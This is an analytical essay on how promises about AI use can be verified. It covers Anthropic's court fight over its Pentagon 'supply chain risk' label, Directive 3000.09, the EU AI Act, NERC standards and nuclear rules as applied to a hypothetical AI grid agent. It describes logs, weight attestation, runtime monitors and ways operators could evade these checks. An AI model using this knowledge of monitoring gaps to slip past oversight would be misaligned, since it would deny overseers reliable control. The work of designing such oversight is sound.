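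Anthropic also lost its free speech claim. The majority accepted that the company has a right to campaign for AI safety, but found that it was excluded for refusing a contract term. Katsas wrote that "the nub of this dispute was contractual", as reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). He noted that the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, when the company had already been campaigning for years.

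Judge Henderson dissented. By Bot Mutiny's account, she read "manipulate" together with neighbouring words such as "sabotage", and concluded that it means deliberate subversion and deception. She thought Congress didn't intend the law to punish a company that openly enforces limits on the use of its product. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. She didn't address free speech, because she thought the statute decided the case.

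The dissent seems more convincing about what purpose such a law should serve. Technical checks deal with secret interference, but the Pentagon can read a limit written into a contract before signing, and can buy from another supplier if the limit is unacceptable. If the same label covers both saboteurs and suppliers that state their terms openly, companies have a reason to leave their limits out of the contract.

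Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, so the exclusion under the 2018 law remained in force. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

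### "Any lawful use"

The contract term that Anthropic refused came from an instruction Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026. It requires an "any lawful use" provision in every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. Anthropic had already agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences.

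The Pentagon has a serious argument for the instruction. Elected leaders and the law should decide how a country fights, not the unelected head of an AI company. Different limits in dozens of contracts could also confuse officers, who would have to remember which supplier's model they were using before asking it for help.

"Any lawful use" is close to the worst possible wording for verification, because whether a use was lawful is a legal judgement. The Pentagon's own lawyers usually make that judgement, often on secret evidence. Logs are more useful for checking claims about events, such as "Claude did not select the target of this strike", which they can support or contradict. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" sets no limits of its own that could be checked in this way.

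OpenAI's contract allows use for "all lawful purposes" and then adds limits, which mostly refer to existing law and policy. This may explain why the Pentagon could sign it. It also means the contract's protection against autonomous weapons depends on what the Pentagon's own rules require.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition covers the whole weapon system, so it applies whether the computer that selects the target is on a drone or in a data centre.

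The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every strike, although many people believe it does. The appropriate level may differ between weapons. For a gun that protects a ship against missiles, it may be enough for a person to switch the gun on and watch it.

Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before development begins and before the weapon enters service. Weapons that attack only targets selected by an operator don't need this review if they have no autonomous mode. The officer-controlled drone in this example would therefore be exempt, but it would need review if it had an autonomous setting, even an unused one. The deputy secretary can waive this review for an urgent military need, but not the separate legal review.

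OpenAI's contract cites the directive's requirement for "rigorous verification, validation, and testing". This is verification in the engineering sense. It produces useful evidence before the weapon enters service, but it doesn't show whether an officer approved a particular strike two years later.

The Pentagon writes the directive, applies it, grants the exceptions and judges whether it has complied. The directive still has some value, because large organisations contain people who take rules seriously, and an official who has signed an approval can be asked about it later. But the directive gives outsiders no right to see the evidence, and the Pentagon can change it without congressional approval.

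The five comparison questions show how little the written limits provide beyond the promise itself:

| Question | Anthropic's usage policy | OpenAI's agreement | "Any lawful use" | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What exactly is claimed? | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where the rules require human control, and no intentional surveillance of Americans | Every use is lawful | Weapons allow appropriate human judgment and pass realistic tests |
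| Who can check it? | The Pentagon and its contractors | OpenAI can check requests and answers, but only the Pentagon can see what follows | Mainly the Pentagon's lawyers | The Pentagon's officials and testers |
| What cheating can the check withstand? | None | Careless or obvious misuse | None | Faulty work by a manufacturer, but not evasion by the Pentagon itself |
| How soon would a breach come to light? | By chance | Within seconds if a request looks suspicious, possibly never if only the use of the answer breaks the rules | After an investigation or a lawsuit, if at all | Before service if a test reveals it, with no fixed time afterwards |
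| What happens then? | The usual remedies for breach of contract | OpenAI may terminate | The usual legal consequences | Officials may withhold approval |

OpenAI's agreement is the only one of the four that gives the other party any evidence of its own, but I think that evidence is much weaker than the word "verify" suggests.

### The Senate's text for the 2027 defence bill

Congress could require better evidence. The Senate's version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill covers human judgment over the use of force, records of how software selects targets, and incident tracking. In early December 2026 Congress was still working on the bill, so none of this was law.

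A law on human judgment would last longer than a directive, because the Pentagon couldn't rewrite it alone. Compliance would be no easier to check, though, unless the law said what a person has to know and do before an attack. An inspector could use logs to check a rule that sets a minimum time for examining each target, with an exception for defence against incoming missiles, but not a rule that only requires "appropriate" judgment.

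Records of target selection would fill the largest gap in both companies' arrangements, because they would show what happened to a model's answer. For the drone, a useful record would include the model version, the vehicles the software considered, how it ranked them, what the officer saw, and whether the officer changed the choice. If the cloud model and the weapon each logged the same request number, an inspector could follow an answer from the data centre to the strike. As with any log, somebody outside the force should hold hashes of these records.

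Incident tracking needs a clear definition of an incident. If only deaths count, the Pentagon won't learn from a case in which the software proposed an ambulance as a target and an officer rejected it. Like crash reports for driverless cars, incident reports also need a total to compare with, in this case the number of targets the software proposed.

The proposed cut to the Pentagon's test office is a step in the wrong direction, because somebody has to examine all this. The office oversees tests of weapons under realistic conditions and reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary, so it is more independent than the units that buy the weapons. AI increases its work because every new version of a model needs new tests. With fewer testers, the Pentagon would have to accept new versions more slowly or rely more on the supplier's own results, even though it has argued in court that it can't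 simply trust a supplier.

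## Promises and checks in critical infrastructure

Power, water, transport and nuclear operators are easier to check than armies. They work under licences, and their regulators can usually enter their sites and demand their records. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at every nuclear power plant. A regulator that sets prices can let a company charge its customers for a sealed recorder. Operators have secrets too, such as the layout of a control network, but they mainly need to keep these from saboteurs rather than from the state that inspects them.

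Much of the critical infrastructure equipment an AI agent would control has no security chip and can't produce an attestation, because a substation controller may stay in service for 20 years and a large transformer for 40. Replacing thousands of controllers just to get signed measurements would rarely be worthwhile, so for the grid agent, attestation has to start at the switching gateway. A recorder installed this year may still be working in 2046, but NIST has proposed to disallow today's most common signature methods after 2035 because of the threat from quantum computers. The recorder therefore needs a way to accept new signature methods, and inspectors need to check that nobody misuses that update process.

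A check can be dangerous if it delays an urgent action. In Beshane's tests, confirming that a record was in permanent storage took 16 milliseconds, about one cycle of the current in a 60-hertz grid. Protective equipment on high-voltage lines often clears a fault in about five cycles, so waiting for that confirmation would make the fault last about a fifth longer.

The sectors also differ in what should happen when a check fails. A water plant can usually keep its last chlorine setting for a few minutes while somebody investigates. A railway can stop its trains. A reactor can shut down, but its fuel keeps producing heat, so the cooling pumps have to keep running whatever the result of the check. The grid has no setting that is always safe, because opening a breaker may cut off a hospital and leaving it closed may burn out a transformer.

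### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest binding law on AI in infrastructure. It excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't apply to the drone. If a power company later used the same software to inspect its lines, the Act would cover that use.

The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Aircraft and railways have their own product laws, which are to incorporate similar requirements over time.

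The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software used solely for purposes such as efficiency or convenience doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The grid agent's supplier decides how to describe its purpose and could call it a tool for cheaper switching, but the agent could still qualify because blacking out a district can endanger people.

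An older passage in the Act's preamble complicates this. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, safety components protect infrastructure directly but "are not necessary in order for the system to function". Read strictly, this would exempt an agent once the grid needed it to run, which makes little sense. The amended articles should prevail over the preamble, but a supplier could still argue for the exemption.

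The European Commission published draft guidelines on these questions in May 2026. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, they add the condition that the operator must be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same agent could therefore be high-risk at a large power company but not at a small, undesignated one. Operators don't have to tell suppliers about their designation, but they can demand high-risk compliance in their purchasing documents.

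The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* don't fully settle which systems are high-risk. Software that finds anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution or shutdowns, but not if it flags the anomalies for a human operator to check, because it then only "exists to enrich the decision-making process". A control room could reasonably describe the same product either way. The Commission also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances from the high-risk category, while acknowledging that a malfunction could affect the grid's stability.

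The grid agent sends commands itself, so it has a weaker case for exemption than any of these. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reads the guidelines as saying that human involvement doesn't affect a system's classification, so having a dispatcher approve the agent's commands wouldn't help. The guidelines are only advice. As the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) notes, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

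### Dates after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities weren't ready in time. The duties now apply to infrastructure systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws from 2 August 2028. So in December 2026, no European inspector can enforce them against a power company or its supplier.

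Systems already on the market before the new date are exempt until their design changes significantly. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. This deadline may apply to some city-owned utilities, depending on whether they count as public authorities.

The exemption covers a type of system, not just the copies already sold. If a supplier sells one grid agent in November 2027, it can still sell identical copies in 2035 without meeting the high-risk requirements. This is a generous exemption for infrastructure that lasts decades. Its effect depends on how often the supplier changes the agent and what counts as a significant change. A hash would show that the weights had changed since 2027, but someone would still have to judge whether the change was significant.

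### Logs, oversight and self-assessment

Under the Act, the company that develops a system is its provider, and the organisation that uses it is the deployer. The grid agent's provider is the supplier, and its deployer is the power company.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The records must help identify risks and major modifications, and support monitoring of the system in use. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. It doesn't explicitly require a grid agent's log to identify the breaker, the dispatcher who approved the command, or the version of the model.

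The supplier must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The power company must do the same with the logs it controls. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* adds that the supplier must explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs, and must give authorities access on request.

Six months is a short retention period for inspections. If an inspector investigates a March switching operation in October, the company may already have lawfully deleted the record. Longer storage would cost little. The agent issues about 26,400 commands a year, so even if each record included a megabyte of grid readings, 30 years of records would fit in less than a terabyte.

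The supplier has to design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The power company has to assign human oversight to competent people with the necessary training and authority. The Act sets no minimum time for a dispatcher to look at a request, so it is unclear whether forty approvals a minute would count as oversight.

Most infrastructure suppliers assess themselves. Among the uses that the European Union's AI Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems currently come under outside assessment bodies. The grid agent's supplier checks its own quality management and technical documents, then signs a declaration that the agent complies. The Act gives outside certifiers' limited experience with such systems as the reason. That was a fair concern in 2024, but self-assessment puts the party with the most to gain from a favourable result in charge.

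A national authority can check the supplier afterwards by demanding documents and, under certain conditions, the source code. A supplier that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The 2026 amendments gave the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of many systems built by the same company as their underlying model, but left infrastructure systems with national authorities. A national energy regulator probably knows less about language models than the AI Office, though it may know more about circuit breakers.

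Responsibility can also move to the power company. If its engineers substantially modify the agent, for example by fine-tuning it, the company may become the provider and have to assess the modified agent itself. From December 2027, the original supplier will have to help by providing documents, describing known failures and giving technical access for tests. This would be useful for rerunning commands on the approved model. But the supplier will not have to help if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

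### Tamper-evident logs and attestation

The Act requires cybersecurity appropriate to the risk but does not prescribe a method, and it requires neither tamper-evident logs nor hardware attestation. *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) includes tamper-evident logs in its framework for checking compliance, but takes them from an auditors' manual and an international management standard, not from the Act.

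The framework sorts requirements into 11 groups. For each check, it specifies whether the inspector examines a safeguard (a control) or measures what the system does (a test), and whether the check concerns the data, the model, the company's processes or the finished product. This helps the inspector see what kind of evidence each requirement produces. All seven checks on human oversight and all four on record-keeping are controls, so an inspector could complete them without observing any breaker operation. Five of the seven checks on robustness are tests.

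Buscemi and colleagues apply the framework to software that detects cyberattacks on cars. They count the manual override as present because engineers can overrule the software's decisions and relabel data during development. Similar evidence for the grid agent would show that the supplier's engineers could correct it in a laboratory, but not that a dispatcher could stop it during live operation. The framework also leaves out sector standards such as IEC 61508, so a grid inspector would have to add them.

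Another European law, the Cyber Resilience Act, comes closer to a technical requirement. From December 2027 it will require digital products to protect programs, commands and settings against changes "not authorised by the user", and to report corruption. But the user of the grid agent is the power company, so this requirement protects against hackers but not against an engineer who swaps the weights on the company's instructions. Meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can also satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity duty.

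Future European standards could fill part of the gap. A supplier that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed compliant unless shown otherwise, so if a standard required signed logs, they would soon become normal practice. The standard should also specify who outside the company holds a copy of the hashes.

### American standards for the grid

The United States has enforceable reliability standards for the grid, though it has no equivalent of the EU AI Act. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. Regional organisations audit companies for compliance, and penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day. In 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty against a utility it did not name, for 127 violations of the security standards.

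Several of these standards would apply to the grid agent's server if it were part of an important control centre, although none was written with AI agents in mind. CIP-010 requires the company to keep a description of the installed software, approve changes to it, and look for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days. The company must also verify the source and integrity of new software where the supplier provides a way to do so. A hash of the weights would fit naturally into this process. But CIP-010 doesn't mention weights, so a company might list the agent's program and overlook the weights file, which determines most of the agent's behaviour.

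CIP-007 requires companies to keep certain security logs for 90 days. These logs cover events such as failed logins and malicious code, but not an AI agent's reasons for opening a breaker. Companies generally have to keep evidence of their compliance for three years, which gives auditors more to examine. NERC also requires certified operators in the positions that control the high-voltage grid in real time. Under this rule, an agent can assist a certified dispatcher but can't take over the post.

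The federal standards mostly cover the high-voltage network. State regulators, whose requirements vary, usually oversee the local lines that supply a district. If the breakers in this example are on such lines, the federal standards may not apply to them.

These standards offer better evidence than the AI Act in that outside auditors examine the operator's own equipment and records. However, an audit may come years after an event and deal mainly with documents. A company could restore the approved software before the auditors arrive, but signed measurements from every restart would make this much harder to hide.

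### CISA's advice

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. Under the guidance, operators should understand the risks of AI, consider whether a task needs it, set up governance and testing, maintain human oversight, and ensure that systems can fail safely.

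It advises against letting language models make safety decisions in these environments, and favours designs that send data out of the control network without opening a permanent way in. Both points count against the grid agent, which has to send commands into that network. A power company could answer that the agent doesn't make the final safety decision, because the gateway blocks unlisted breakers and separate equipment clears faults. This answer holds only if the gateway is the sole route to the breakers.

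CISA and its partners also warn that operators may lose their manual skills if they rely too much on AI. The utility has to hold exercises in which dispatchers run the grid without the agent, because logs and signatures can't restore those skills. The guidance is voluntary, so a utility can ignore it unless a regulator or a contract requires the same thing.

### What nuclear regulators accept

Nuclear regulators put more of the burden on the operator to show that a change is safe. A US plant can make some changes without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission first, but it needs approval if, for example, a change would more than minimally increase the likelihood that important safety equipment malfunctions, or make a new kind of accident possible. These effects are hard to rule out with a large AI model, because even three million test runs without a failure are only evidence that the failure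 rate is below one in a million.

Backup systems help less if they share software. A plant may have four separate channels that can each detect a dangerous condition, but if all four use the same model, one unusual input may cause them all to fail. The NRC therefore expects designers of digital safety systems to address such common-cause failures, often by adding equipment that works differently. A simple non-AI trip circuit alongside the model would be much better evidence of safety than a fourth copy of the model.

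In September 2024 the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper on AI. They looked mainly at how serious a failure would be and how much the AI decides without a person. They also favoured designing the surrounding plant so that it stays safe if the AI fails. This approach leaves plenty of room for low-risk uses, such as the AI tool that California's Diablo Canyon plant began using in 2024 to search technical documents. A model that controlled the reactor's emergency cooling would need a different kind of safety case.

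The joint paper is advice, while the licensing rules are binding. The documents on both sides of the Atlantic divide as follows:

| Document | Legal force in December 2026 | Who checks the operator or supplier |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's high-risk duties | Binding from 2 December 2027 | The supplier itself, then a national authority |
| European Commission's draft guidelines | Advice | Nobody |
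| NERC standards | Binding on the companies and equipment they cover | Regional auditors |
| CISA guidance | Advice | Nobody |
| NRC licensing rules | Binding | The NRC |
| Nuclear regulators' joint paper on AI | Advice | Nobody |

### What an audit of the supplier adds

None of these inspectors normally sees how an AI company trains its models or protects them from theft and tampering. Outside audits of AI developers could fill that gap. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine four risks: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and wider social harm such as addiction to AI. They recommend the lowest of their four assurance levels for frontier AI generally, and the next level up as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

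At the second level, the grid agent's supplier could no longer rely mainly on its own statements. Auditors might find that the supplier had left a serious failure out of its test report, or that too many employees could alter the agent's weights. The power company would struggle to discover either problem on its own.

But these audits cover the developer, and the developer doesn't decide which breakers the agent can open. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a whole organisation by one of its parts, such as a single model. The same reasoning applies to judging the power company by an audit of its supplier, because a model with an excellent audit can still be placed behind a badly configured gateway.

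Brundage and colleagues recommend putting audit requirements into public purchasing, especially in high-stakes fields such as health and defence. An energy regulator could similarly allow only audited models in control rooms. The audit report should then include the hash of the audited version. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. With the hash in the report, the switching gateway could detect one such case, because attestation would show that the model was no longer the audited version.

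The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, makes audits of developers more likely. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to choose auditors before they know exactly what the auditors will check. The commitments are voluntary, and those on safety teams and audits concern the companies' own controls. They don't provide for inspections of a power company's control room, or cover a supplier outside the six that adapts one of their models for the grid.

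### The grid agent, duty by duty

An inspector visiting the power company today would have to rely mostly on older laws. In the EU, the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity lets national authorities inspect important energy companies and request evidence of their security measures. In the United States, a NERC auditor could ask for software inventories and change approvals if the standards covered the server. The table combines these powers with the AI Act's coming duties. The company could provide all the evidence in the table's second column now if its regulator or licence required it.

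| Duty | Evidence to ask for now | Stronger technical check | Cost in delay or maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control changes to the software | Inventory, approvals and test reports | Attestation that includes the weights and the breaker list | Usually under a second per check, plus new reference values after every update |
| Record events | The switching log and a list of what it records | A stored record before each non-urgent command, with hashes held outside the company | About 16 milliseconds per command, and an exception for fault protection |
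| Keep the records | Retention settings and the oldest entries | An encrypted copy in an outside archive | Storage, and replacement of keys and signature methods over decades |
| Keep people in control | Training records and a live test of the stop command | Signed approvals, with the time each request was on screen | Dispatchers' time |
| Perform reliably and safely | The supplier's test results and known failures | A runtime monitor, and reruns of commands on identical hardware | A second server, and new tests after updates |
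| Report serious incidents | Incident reports and outage figures | Comparison with breaker counters and a neighbour's measurements | Site visits and an agreement to share data |

Software control is the best place to start, because the other evidence means little if nobody knows which agent produced it. The delay is small, but updates take work. If the supplier released a new model every week, the nine-day run of 8 million simulated commands would not finish before the next release. The company could install fewer updates, or rely on the gateway's monitor for the most important limits.

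Signed approvals take staff time. If one command in ten concerns an unlisted breaker, dispatchers will receive about 220 requests a month. At two minutes each, that is a little over seven hours of work, which a control room can easily handle. A storm, however, could bring fifty requests in an hour, and these would take 100 minutes to check. The company should decide beforehand which requests can wait and when dispatchers should switch the agent off. If it leaves these decisions until the storm, dispatchers will probably start giving valid signatures to requests they haven't read.

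Incident reports need a check that doesn't depend on the company's own judgement. Under the AI Act, the supplier will normally have 15 days to report a serious incident, but only two if it causes a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. A supplier might argue that a six-hour blackout was reversible because power was restored. The power company, as the deployer, will also have to inform the supplier and the authorities. According to appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping*, a deployer's duties also include suspending use of the system. The regulator can compare the reports with outage figures and breaker counters to find incidents that nobody reported. It should also ask the dispatchers to show that they can run the grid for a day without the agent, since a company that can't do this will be reluctant to suspend it.
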